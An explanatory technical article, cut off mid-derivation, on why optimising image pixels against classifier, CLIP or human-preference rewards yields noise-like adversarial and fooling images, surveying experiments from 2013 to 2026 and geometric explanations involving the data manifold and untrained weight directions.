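# Why optimising an image's pixels against a reward produces adversarial images, and how generative models are used to prevent it

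## Images, rewards and the region where real images lie

A neural network can score an image for how likely it is to show a cat, how well it fits a caption or how much people would like it. Such a network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how to change each pixel to raise the score, change all the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeat. The result is usually noise or a distorted texture that scores very highly but does not look like anything recognisable. This failure is closely related to adversarial examples, which are photographs altered so that a classifier gets them badly wrong although people see nothing amiss. The main remedies either make the scoring network more robust or use a second network, a trained image generator, to keep the search near images that look real.

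### Pixel space

Image classifiers commonly take colour images 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image of this size consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If each number runs from 0 to 1, the image is a point in a 150,528-dimensional cube. This cube, called pixel space, contains every picture of that size that anyone could take or draw.

Pixel space also contains noise-like images, and *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) describes it as consisting almost entirely of them. Someone who filled in the 150,528 values at random would get something like television static, however many times they tried.

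### Scorers and rewards

A scorer is a differentiable network that takes an image x and returns one number, the reward r(x). The simplest case is a classifier, which assigns a probability to each class on a fixed list. The reward for "cat" is the logarithm of the cat probability, ln p(cat | x). The logarithm keeps the gradient usable when the probability starts close to zero.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, needs no fixed list. One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another turns a text into a vector of the same length. Training on captioned images moved the vectors of matching images and texts closer together. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, use CLIP in the standard way to score images. They fix a text such as "a photo of a cat" and use the cosine of the angle between the image's vector and the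 text's vector as the reward. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

A human-preference model learns from votes. People see two images made for the same prompt c and pick the one they prefer, and the model has to turn many such choices into a number for each single image. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) writes as

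P(x_w preferred to x_l) = σ( r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c) ), with σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

Two images with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and when the rewards differ by 2, about 88% of voters should choose the higher-scoring image. Training adjusts the network to make the votes people cast as probable as possible. Only differences between rewards enter the formula, so a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. The formula also assumes that an image's quality doesn't depend on the image it is paired with.

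Many preference models are CLIP or a similar network with further training. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) list HPS and PickScore as descendants of CLIP, and ImageReward as built on BLIP, another image-and-text model. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent and much larger scorer in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They started from Qwen3.6-27B, a model that reads both text and images, gave it a single numerical output, and trained it on about 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators. Even that many votes cover only the sort of picture that image generators make. Elsewhere in pixel space, the reward depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

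### Gradient ascent on an image

The gradient of the reward, ∇r(x), is a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each coordinate of the image. Each number is the rate at which the reward would change if that coordinate alone went up slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also makes training possible, computes the whole list at once. Pixel-space gradient ascent then repeats one update:

x_new = x + η ∇r(x)

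Here η is the step size, a small positive number. For a small enough step, no other change of the same overall length raises the reward by more. Values below 0 become 0, and values above 1 become 1. Salvatore and colleagues run this loop on classifiers. They start from an image of random values, alternate a step that raises the class log-probability with a correction back into the cube, and stop when the network gives the class a probability above 0.9.

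Training a network uses the same calculus on different variables:

w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

where w stands for the network's weights and L for its average error over many images. In training the images stay fixed and the weights move to fit them. In pixel-space ascent the weights stay fixed and the image moves, towards whatever those weights reward. Nothing in the update refers to how the image looks, and apart from the limits of the cube nothing holds it back.

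### The data manifold

Suppose a camera on a circular track photographs a lamp. The camera's angle alone determines each photograph, so the photographs form a curve in pixel space, even though each has 150,528 coordinates. If the lamp's brightness also varies, they form a surface. The intrinsic dimension of a set of data is the number of variables needed to describe it. The data manifold is the thin, low-dimensional region in or near which real images lie, and images away from it are called off-manifold.

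*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) repeats two older arguments that photographs in general lie near a low-dimensional surface in pixel space. Changing the contrast or brightness of a photograph gives other plausible photographs close to it, and random pixels almost never form a picture. The paper estimates that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has an intrinsic dimension between 26 and 43. Even at the higher figure, a random direction in a pixel space of 150,528 dimensions has on average only about 0.03% of its squared length (43/150,528) along the surface, and the rest leads off it. The surface also curves. The pixel-by-pixel average of two photographs is a double exposure, which is not a natural image, so the straight line between two real images passes through unreal ones.

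Calling the set of real images a "manifold" is an idealisation, and probably wrong if taken literally. A mathematical manifold has the same dimension everywhere and never branches. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, point out that most real data break both rules, and that being low-dimensional is unrelated to being a manifold. Three lines meeting in a Y, for example, are one-dimensional but not a manifold. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, argue that images lie on several separate pieces of differing dimension. A handwritten 8 plausibly takes more variables to describe than a handwritten 1, and a gradual change from a 2 into an 8 passes through shapes that are neither. Brown and colleagues found that training one generator per class worked better than training a single generator on all classes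 with the same amount of compute on four of five image sets, though on one of the four the difference was well within the error bars.

*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) states its theorems for images exactly on a manifold, but grants that real images only concentrate near it and calls the manifold's low dimension an "empirical and conjectural premise". The problem of optimised images requires only the weaker claim that, from any real photograph, few directions lead to other real photographs and a great many lead to something else.

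### Adversarial examples and reward hacking

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a network's output changes greatly while a person sees no matching change. Given an image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ, with size within a limit ε, that makes the classifier's top class for x + δ wrong. A common limit for small images is 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. A standard way to find δ is gradient ascent on the classifier's error, cutting δ back to the limit after any step that exceeds it.

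Reward hacking occurs when the measured reward rises but the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. Ban and colleagues observed it when they trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev to maximise either PickScore or their own preference model. The reward kept climbing while quality levelled off and then fell. Hong and colleagues tested scorers on 202 pairs of images, each with one sound image and one with visible flaws. HPS gave the sound image the higher reward in only 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. Both groups optimised a generator's weights rather than pixels, so reward hacking does not require the access to individual pixels that an adversarial attack uses.

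### Generators

A generative model learns from a collection of examples to produce new ones that could have come from the same source. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as making the model's distribution close to the unknown distribution of the data. Such a model contains information that a scorer lacks about which images are likely to occur. A trained generator used to keep an optimised image similar to real images is called a generative prior.

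In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z), while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones. As the two train together, the generator gets better at producing images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. The list z is often short. One version of BigGAN, a GAN trained on ImageNet, takes 128 numbers and returns an image with 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 values. Its outputs therefore cover a region of at most 128 dimensions. Pope and colleagues used this limit to check their estimates of dimension on GAN-generated images.

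A generator can produce unrealistic images even if its outputs form a low-dimensional set. Brown and colleagues prove that a continuous generator fed from one connected region of inputs produces a connected set of images. If real images form several separate sets, a generator that covers them must also produce images in the gaps between them.

### Diffusion, flow and the one-step clean estimate

Diffusion models go from noise to an image in many small steps. Training begins with the reverse, the gradual ruin of a real image x_0:

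x_t = √a_t · x_0 + σ_t · noise

The noise in each coordinate is drawn independently from the standard normal distribution. At t = 0 the image is intact (a_t = 1, σ_t = 0). As t grows, a_t falls towards zero and σ_t rises, until hardly anything of the image remains. Many diffusion models keep a_t + σ_t² = 1, which holds the overall variance steady. Flow-matching models commonly blend the image and noise linearly, with √a_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t. According to *Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (2025), the two families share this form of corruption and differ in the schedule of the two coefficients.

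The main network in such a model is the denoiser, which takes x_t and the noise level, returns a guess at x_0, and is trained to minimise the squared error. The best possible guess by that measure is E[x_0 | x_t], the average of all the clean images that could lie behind x_t, each weighted by its probability given x_t. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) calls this average the minimum mean square error estimate of the clean image. The denoiser's guess from a single pass partway through sampling is called the one-step clean estimate.

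Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, connects the estimate to the probability of noisy images. Write p_t for the density of images at noise level t. For a known clean image, x_t follows a bell curve centred on √a_t · x_0 with variance σ_t², and the gradient of that curve's logarithm is (√a_t · x_0 − x_t) / σ_t², an arrow from the noisy image back towards the centre. The clean image is in fact unknown, so one averages the arrow over every candidate, weighted by how probable each is given x_t. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, proves that this average is exactly the gradient of log p_t. Rearranged, it reads:

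E[x_0 | x_t] = ( x_t + σ_t² ∇log p_t(x_t) ) / √a_t

So a network trained only to remove noise also learns which way to move a noisy image to make it more probable. (The literature calls ∇log p_t the "score", which is unrelated to a scorer's reward.) *Continuous-Time Distribution Matching for Few-Step Diffusion Distillation* (2026) shows that the same identity holds for flow models, with √a_t replaced by 1 − t and σ_t by t.

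The estimate is an average, so it may not look like a real image. Suppose a data set has two pictures, one all black and one all white. When x_t is so noisy that it could have come from either, the best guess is grey, which is not in the data set. For the same reason, the one-step clean estimate of a photograph is blurry early in sampling, and it sharpens as the noise falls and fewer candidates remain.

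To make a new image, the sampler draws pure random noise, the starting noise, and lowers the noise level step by step with the denoiser's help. Some samplers add a little fresh randomness on the way. Others add none, and then the starting noise alone determines the finished image. Lu shows that with an exact denoiser both kinds produce images from the same distribution. Flow models normally work in the deterministic way, following a velocity that Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, write as a weighted sum of the current point and the one-step clean estimate. The starting noise has as many coordinates as the image it becomes, unlike the short code of a GAN. (Many large models run the whole process on a compressed version of the image, and the noise then has that version's size.)

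### Steering the sampling or searching the inputs

A generator can restrain an optimiser in two ways. The first, called guidance, steers the sampling. The sampler leaves the starting noise as drawn and, at each step, adds a term based on the reward gradient to the denoiser's own correction. The denoiser moves the sample towards probable images, while the reward term moves it towards high-scoring ones. A poorly chosen reward term can still overpower the denoiser. *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) proves, for a simple case, that a raw reward gradient can drive the sample out of the region where the data lie.

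The other is to search the generator's inputs. The generator and its sampling procedure stay frozen, and gradient ascent acts on the noise or code z in place of the pixels:

z_new = z + η ∇r(G(z))

with the gradient now taken with respect to z. The scorer and the step rule are the same as before, but the image can change only in ways that the generator turns a change of input into.

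## Noise that classifiers and CLIP accept as a cat

In December 2013 two groups published experiments in which they held a trained classifier fixed and used its gradients to change an image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see what a network had learned about each class. Their classifier had trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and they looked for the image x that maximised

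S_c(x) − λ‖x‖²

Here S_c is the network's raw output for class c, before the outputs become probabilities, and λ sets the strength of a penalty. The group had subtracted the average training photograph from every image, so x = 0 stands for that average. The ascent started there, and the penalty counted against images far from it. The resulting images are strange, but parts such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles are recognisable. A single image shows several aspects of its class at once.

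Simonyan and colleagues chose to maximise S_c rather than the class probability because the probability can also rise when the outputs for other classes fall. It equals exp(S_c) divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. They also tried maximising the probability and got visually weaker images. Most of the later experiments in this section maximise the probability or its logarithm.

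Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from photographs that the network already classified correctly. They chose a wrong label l and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it, by minimising

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and c sets how heavily changes to the photograph are penalised. The group searched over c for a change just large enough to make the network choose l. In one set of examples, AlexNet, then a leading ImageNet classifier, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. The average change over 64 photographs was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps of a colour value.

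The direction of such a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, which made them hardly readable, but 51% were still classified correctly. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Between 2% and 87% of the digits altered to fool one network also fooled another, depending on the pair of networks.

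### Fooling images

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) uses the term "fooling image" for a picture that people can't recognise but that a network assigns to a familiar class with near certainty. The researchers made such images in three ways, all without starting from a photograph.

The first was an evolutionary algorithm that randomly mutated pixel values and kept the images that scored highest. For every digit, it took under 50 generations to produce images that look like static but that a handwritten-digit network classified as that digit with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was only about 22%, although 45 classes had an image above 99%.

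The second method evolved small formulas that turn a pixel's position into a colour. Such formulas tend to produce symmetry and repetition. After 5,000 generations, the method had produced bold patterns that the classifier labelled with a median confidence of 88%. The pattern for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Removing some of the repeated elements from a pattern often lowered the confidence slightly.

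The third method was gradient ascent on the class probability, starting from the average photograph plus a little noise. It reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. Adding a penalty like Simonyan's made the images more recognisable and the confidence slightly lower.

The two evolutionary methods found fooling images using only the network's outputs, so gradients are not necessary, though they make the search much faster.

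Nguyen and colleagues then added the fooling images to the training set as a separate class and retrained the networks. After 15 rounds of this, evolution still found new images that the digit network classified with 99.99% confidence. For the ImageNet network, one round cut the median confidence from 88% to 12%, but the retrained network had partly learned to detect the images' style. It also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same kind of formula in the fooling class. When they averaged the outputs of three different networks, evolution still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

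The paper also suggested a remedy. A classifier learns only the probability of a label given an image. A model that also learned the probability of the image itself could lower its confidence when an image is very unlikely to occur. In 2014, no generative model worked well enough on images as varied as ImageNet's to test this.

### Whether people see anything in the images

Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether these images are unrecognisable to people in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed 200 people 48 of the evolved patterns, each with the network's label and a random alternative. People picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance. With eight of the evolved static images, 81% of participants matched images to labels more often than chance.

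Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found the agreement much weaker than it sounded. When people had to choose among all 48 labels, they agreed with the network on about 10% of images, against 2% by chance. A few images, such as one of a chain-link fence, depicted their class, but many of the others only hinted at it. For example, people could pick the network's label "volcano" for a fluorescent orange curve when none of the alternatives were orange or curved. The hint didn't help when the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Over ten images, alternatives like these cut agreement from 50% to 28.5%, with chance at 25%.

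In one experiment, Dujmović and colleagues started with images of independent random pixels and used gradients to make AlexNet or ResNet-18, another ImageNet classifier, confidently assign them to a class. Participants saw three of these images next to real photographs of one class and had to pick the image that belonged with the photographs. They did no better than chance, overall or on any single image. Gradient ascent from noise can therefore raise the score without producing visible clues that people can use, whereas the evolved images do contain some.

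Optimising an image for a stricter target than a single class probability can still produce something people don't recognise. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) changed noise until it produced nearly the same activations (the outputs of a network's internal units) in a chosen layer as a particular photograph did. People then sorted the results into 16 categories. They did well when the match was at an early layer, but their accuracy fell close to chance for the last layers of all ten vision networks tested, where many of the images still looked like noise.

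### How much of pixel space counts as a cat

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the region a classifier assigns to a class is much larger than the part real examples occupy. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli tried to measure this region in 2026. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of inputs that the network confidently assigns to that class, which in most of their experiments means every image in the pixel cube with a class probability above 0.9. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and running gradient ascent on the pixels. Most of the work used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 × 3).

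The group summarised the finished images, up to a million per class, with two estimates of dimension. The participation ratio starts from the variances λ_1, λ_2, … of the images along the principal directions of their spread:

PR = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

If the images vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is exactly k. If a few directions hold most of the variance, the ratio is close to the number of those directions.

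The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses small distances instead. It divides each image's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. On a smooth d-dimensional set, the probability that this ratio is at most m is 1 − m^(−d), so d can be estimated from the ratios. The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, but only 3% farther in 24. The number of samples needed grows exponentially with d, and with too few the method underestimates d, so its estimate for the network's images is a lower bound.

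For a standard CIFAR-10 classifier, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10, and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate was about 24. At full size, with the threshold lowered to 0.8, a standard ImageNet classifier had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, while real images of one class had a ratio of about 20.

CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, also gave noise high scores. Salvatore and colleagues stopped the ascent at a cosine similarity of 0.6. Natural photographs reach only about 0.3 with a fitting caption, so the optimised noise scored much higher for "a photo of a bedroom" than an actual photo of a bedroom does. The participation ratio was over 135,000. The ascent worked just as well for the meaningless text "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg", so a high CLIP similarity reached this way doesn't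 even show that the text has a meaning. The images for that text look like the images for the bedroom.

(By this definition an ordinary bedroom photograph lies outside CLIP's perceptual manifold for bedrooms, since it scores 0.3. The strict threshold doesn't help the optimiser, though. Lowering it would only let more images in.)

### Why every image might lie close to every class

Salvatore and colleagues use these dimensions to explain adversarial examples. A random point in a room is usually closer to a given sheet than to a given thread of similar length, because it can be separated from the sheet in only one direction. Likewise, a set that extends in nearly all the directions of pixel space should be close to almost every image, including photographs of other classes.

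Their calculation treats the class region as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, and places its centre at random in the cube. A coordinate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has variance 1/12, so the difference between a random image and the random centre has variance 1/6 in each coordinate. The D − d directions outside the ellipsoid then contribute (D − d)/6 to the expected squared distance. Within the ellipsoid's own directions, the image typically lies √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part beyond the ellipsoid's effective radius R counts:

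expected squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + ( max{0, √(d/6) − R} )²

With D = 3,072 and d = 3,060, the first term is 2. If this is spread evenly over the image, each value changes by about 6.5 of the 255 colour steps, within the usual adversarial limit of 8. With d = 20, the first term alone is about 509, or roughly 104 steps per value.

The ellipsoid is a crude model. For the second term to vanish at d = 3,060, R must be about 22.6, and an ellipsoid that large would stick far out of a cube with sides of length 1. The formula shows why distance could shrink as dimension grows, but we can't use it to predict the distance for a real network.

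The group therefore measured it on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy varied widely. Robust accuracy here is the share of test photographs that a network still classifies correctly when an attack can change every colour value by up to 8 steps. More robust networks had lower-dimensional class regions. In one network with 43% robust accuracy, the participation ratio ranged from about 1,400 for dogs to about 3,000 for frogs. In the most robust networks it averaged about 250, still far above the 10 for photographs. The squared distance from random noise to the class region rose from near zero for the highest-dimensional regions to about 600 for the lowest. Experiments on ImageNet networks showed the same trends. Some of the finished images looked like the animal in question, but only among the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks.

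### What the dimension estimates measure

The figure of 3,060 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ascent starts from images that are random in all 3,072 coordinates. A standard network needs only a tiny change to reach 0.9, so the finished images keep almost all the spread of the original noise. A million unoptimised noise images would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, because a finite sample slightly lowers the estimate, from 3,072 to 3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000). If every ascent had started from a flat colour and moved as little, the ratio would have been close to 3, since flat colours differ only in their amounts of red, green and blue.

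The comparison with people is also flawed. Strictly, the set of images with a cat probability above 0.9 has all 3,072 dimensions in any continuous network, because a small enough change to any of them keeps the probability above 0.9. The set of images that people would call a cat also has all 3,072 dimensions, since a photograph of a cat with faint noise over it is still a photograph of a cat. The value of 10 describes a collection of clean photographs, a much smaller set than everything a person would accept. The gap between networks and people is probably still very large, given how the optimised images look, but these numbers don't measure it.

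Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) avoid the first problem in an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, which has two of the same authors. They started from training photographs of other classes and let the optimiser change each image only along combinations of d random directions in pixel space. Flat sets in D dimensions generally meet once their dimensions add up to D, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. So if the optimiser needs d* directions to reach a class reliably, the class region behaves like a set of dimension D − d*. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with over 90% test accuracy, this came to more than 3,000 of the 3,072 dimensions for each of the ten classes. Fewer than 72 random directions were therefore enough to turn a photograph of something else into a "cat" at 50% probability. The group also reports that the choice of starting images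 made no difference.

The second method is also biased. The theorem behind it concerns how wide the class region appears from the starting image, and a small region nearby can appear as wide as a large one far away. Both methods are therefore better evidence that the class region is close to images throughout the cube than that it is large. A region can be close to them and still be very small. One example is the set of all images in which 12 chosen values lie within 0.0005 of 0.5 and the other 3,060 are free. Its participation ratio is 3,060, and the average squared distance to it from a random image is about 1, but it takes up only 10^(−36) of the cube.

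An image has adversarial examples if images that the classifier assigns to another class lie close to it. Salvatore and colleagues measured this distance by running gradient ascent from noise and from natural photographs of other classes. The distances were slightly shorter from the photographs.

These experiments don't establish whether high dimension causes the vulnerability, because none of them changed a network's dimension and measured the effect on its robustness. Robust networks have usually been trained on adversarial examples, which directly teaches them to keep other classes away from each photograph, and their lower dimension could be a by-product of that training. The measured link between dimension and distance is also partly a result of measuring both on the same finished images. An ascent that stops after a short distance keeps the full spread of its starting noise, while a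 long one can lose it. Salvatore and colleagues point out that none of their networks was trained explicitly for low dimension. A better test would be to train a network for low dimension, without adversarial examples, and then attack it.

Fort and colleagues also found the opposite trend in 2022. Networks with higher-dimensional class regions tended to be more accurate, and more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Wider networks and larger training sets also raised the dimension. Averaging several networks was the exception, since it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension. The two findings can both be right, because random corruption is a much milder test than an attack, and the 2022 comparisons did not include the adversarially trained networks that produce the later trend. A change in dimension alone therefore doesn't show whether a network has become more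 robust.

### The same ascent with a different start

Fooling images and adversarial examples look like opposite failures. In one, the network finds an object where people see nothing, and in the other it misses an object that people see plainly. The calculation behind them is nearly the same. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates Szegedy's method with a squared distance, and with the sign reversed and the log-probability as the reward it becomes

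maximise ln p(l | x) − c‖x − x_0‖²

where x_0 is the starting image. If x_0 is a photograph of a dog, l is "cat" and c is as large as it can be while the label still changes, the result is an adversarial example. If x_0 is random noise and c is zero, the result is a fooling image. Simonyan's class pictures fit the same pattern, with the average photograph as x_0 and the raw class output in place of the log-probability.

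| Work | Starting image | What the ascent raises | Limit on distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simonyan and colleagues | average photograph | raw class output | penalty |
| Szegedy and colleagues | photograph of another class | probability of a wrong label | penalty, as strong as possible |
| Nguyen and colleagues, gradient version | average photograph with slight noise | class probability | none in the basic version |
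| Salvatore and colleagues | random noise | class log-probability | none |

In a standard network, the distance limit has less effect than one might expect, because an ascent from noise stops close to where it began even without a penalty. The finished image therefore still looks like noise. An ascent from a dog photograph also stops close to its start, and the result still looks like a dog. In both cases, the change that produced the "cat" is too small or too scattered for a person to notice. The next section explains why the gradient favours such changes.

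Adversarial attacks and ascent from noise use the same calculation, but a change that makes a network more robust to one may not help with the other. An attack tests the network only near photographs, while ascent from noise tests it far from any photograph. Feather and colleagues found something like this with their noise images matched to a photograph's activations. Some changes to a network made the images easier for people to recognise without making the network more robust to attack.

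## Why the gradient points away from real images

In a standard classifier, the gradient for "cat" mostly adds faint noise to an image rather than fur and whiskers, even though the classifier was trained on photographs. Researchers have variously attributed this to the number of values in an image, the directions that training does not constrain, the angle of the boundary between classes, and fine patterns that people overlook. Most of this work concerns adversarial examples, but optimising an image from noise uses the same gradient.

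### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start with the simplest possible scorer, a weighted sum of the image's n values:

r(x) = w·x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_n x_n

The gradient of this reward is w itself. Suppose no value may change by more than ε. The reward then rises most if every value moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have an average size of m, the rise is

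ε · m · n

For an image with 150,528 values and a change of 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record, this comes to about 590m. If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. With weights all of size m, the reward then typically changes by √150,528 × m / 255, or about 1.5m. Both changes are equally invisible, but the first has almost 400 times the effect, which is why random noise does so much less harm than an attack.

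Deep networks are nonlinear, but many of their parts are close to linear. A ReLU unit, for example, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tested how well a linear approximation holds by altering images with a single step along the sign of the gradient, which they called the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, with a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a network of piecewise linear units misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Training on images with random noise of the same size added barely helped, leaving error rates under attack of 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, because random noise almost never lines up with the gradient.

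So a small step can have a large effect, and the reward is close enough to linear for a single gradient to find that step. This doesn't yet explain why the step looks like noise. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) describes a linear classifier for which it doesn't look like noise. The images are 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is always random, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier had weights near zero for the left half and nearly equal weights for the right half. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turns the right half grey and then white, which produces a genuine image of the white class. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so those two properties alone don't make a gradient point away from real images.

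Tanay and Griffin also object that although the rise of εmn grows with the number of values, w·x can grow just as fast, in which case the rise is no larger in proportion to w·x. To test this, they enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. At both sizes, fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel.

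However, enlarging a digit adds pixels but no detail. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for detailed pictures. The researchers shrank high-resolution images of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes to four sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and trained 192 networks. For the most robust network at each size, they measured the mean squared change per value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the smallest size to the largest, this change fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the AI-generated scenes.

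Dimension therefore matters in practice, but the best-known theorems about it don't explain why. They rely on the fact that almost every point in a high-dimensional cube is close to any region that fills a fair share of the cube. To apply this to photographs, they assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated that real classes take up a share of the cube that shrinks at least exponentially as the dimension grows. Their estimates may be too low, because they had at most a few thousand original images per class, often only a few hundred, and added altered copies to make up the numbers. For classes as concentrated as they estimated, one of the main theorems gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which guarantees nothing. They conclude that high-dimensional geometry alone "may be insufficient" to explain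 adversarial examples.

In the toy problem with the black and white halves, the gradient points to real images because the weights match the way the images differ. If a network's weights also contain patterns that no photograph would show, the arithmetic of εmn applies to those patterns too. Why does training leave them there?

### Directions that training leaves alone

In the linear case, one can show that training is unable to remove them. The training error depends on each image x_i only through the reward w·x_i. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to the weights is

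∇L(w) = Σ g_i x_i

where the number g_i is the rate at which the error changes with the reward of image i. Every update to the weights is therefore a weighted sum of training images. Now suppose that all the images lie in a flat subspace P, with d dimensions out of D. Any weighted sum of them lies in P too. Split the weights into a part within the subspace and a part perpendicular to it:

w = w_P + w_⊥

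Training changes w_P and never touches w_⊥, which keeps its random initial value. Nothing in the data reveals this, because w_⊥·x = 0 for every image in P, so the leftover part affects neither the training error nor the test error. But the gradient with respect to the image includes both parts:

∇r(x) = w_P + w_⊥

Suppose a scorer is trained to give brighter images a higher reward, and every training image has two pixels of equal brightness. The scorer's weights start at 0.5 and −0.3. Each update adds the same amount to both weights because the two pixels are equal. After training has added 1 to each, the weights are 1.5 and 0.7, so they still differ by 0.8. The scorer correctly gives brighter images a higher reward, but gradient ascent brightens the first pixel about twice as fast as the second, producing an image unlike any in the data.

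In this example only one direction leads out of the subspace, but in pixel space nearly all of them do. If the initial weights are independent with variance 1/D, a common choice, the expected squared length of w_⊥ is (D − d)/D, which is almost 1 when d is small. During ascent, the share of the reward gained outside the subspace is ‖w_⊥‖² / ‖w‖². When ascent starts from random noise, most of the noise lies outside the subspace, and no step removes it because the scorer doesn't penalise it.

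Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, extend the argument to a small non-linear network,

r(x) = Σ u_i max(0, w_i·x)

with m units. Training changes the weights w_i, while each u_i stays fixed at plus or minus 1/√m. As before, the parts of the w_i outside the subspace keep their initial values. Melamed and colleagues prove that, at any image in the subspace, the part of the gradient that points outside very probably has a length of at least

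√( k(D − d) / (2mD) )

where k is the number of units active for that image. If half the units are active and d is small, this is about 0.5 however large D becomes. The length of a typical image, by contrast, grows with √D. When there are many more outside directions than units, the group also proves that a single direction outside the subspace can flip the network's decision for images anywhere in it. Near the class boundary, the change needed is small compared with the image.

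If the leftover weights cause the problem, smaller initial weights should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues tested this by training a three-layer network on handwritten digits projected onto a 32-dimensional subspace. When the first layer's initial weights were smaller, attacks outside the subspace and unrestricted attacks both needed larger changes to succeed, while attacks within the subspace were about as easy as before. This is good evidence for the explanation, because the experiment changed the initial weights and kept the data the same.

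Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each training step, also reduces the leftover part. After T steps, a fraction (1 − ηλ)^T of it remains, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0001 and 100,000 steps, about 37% of it still remains.

Real images don't lie in a flat subspace, though. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions hold 95% of the variance of CIFAR-10. The other 2,856 directions hold the remaining 5%, so training still acts weakly on them. A curved surface can also bend through every direction of pixel space, in which case training can change every part of the weights. Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem.

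Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, prove a weaker statement that does cover curved surfaces. Take any smooth function f on a data manifold S, and choose (smoothly) any gradient perpendicular to S at each of its points. Then some smooth function F on the whole of pixel space equals f on S and has exactly the chosen perpendicular gradient there. To see why, describe points near S by coordinates u along the surface and v_1, v_2, … across it, with every v equal to zero on S itself. Then define

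F(u, v) = f(u) + c_1(u) v_1 + c_2(u) v_2 + …

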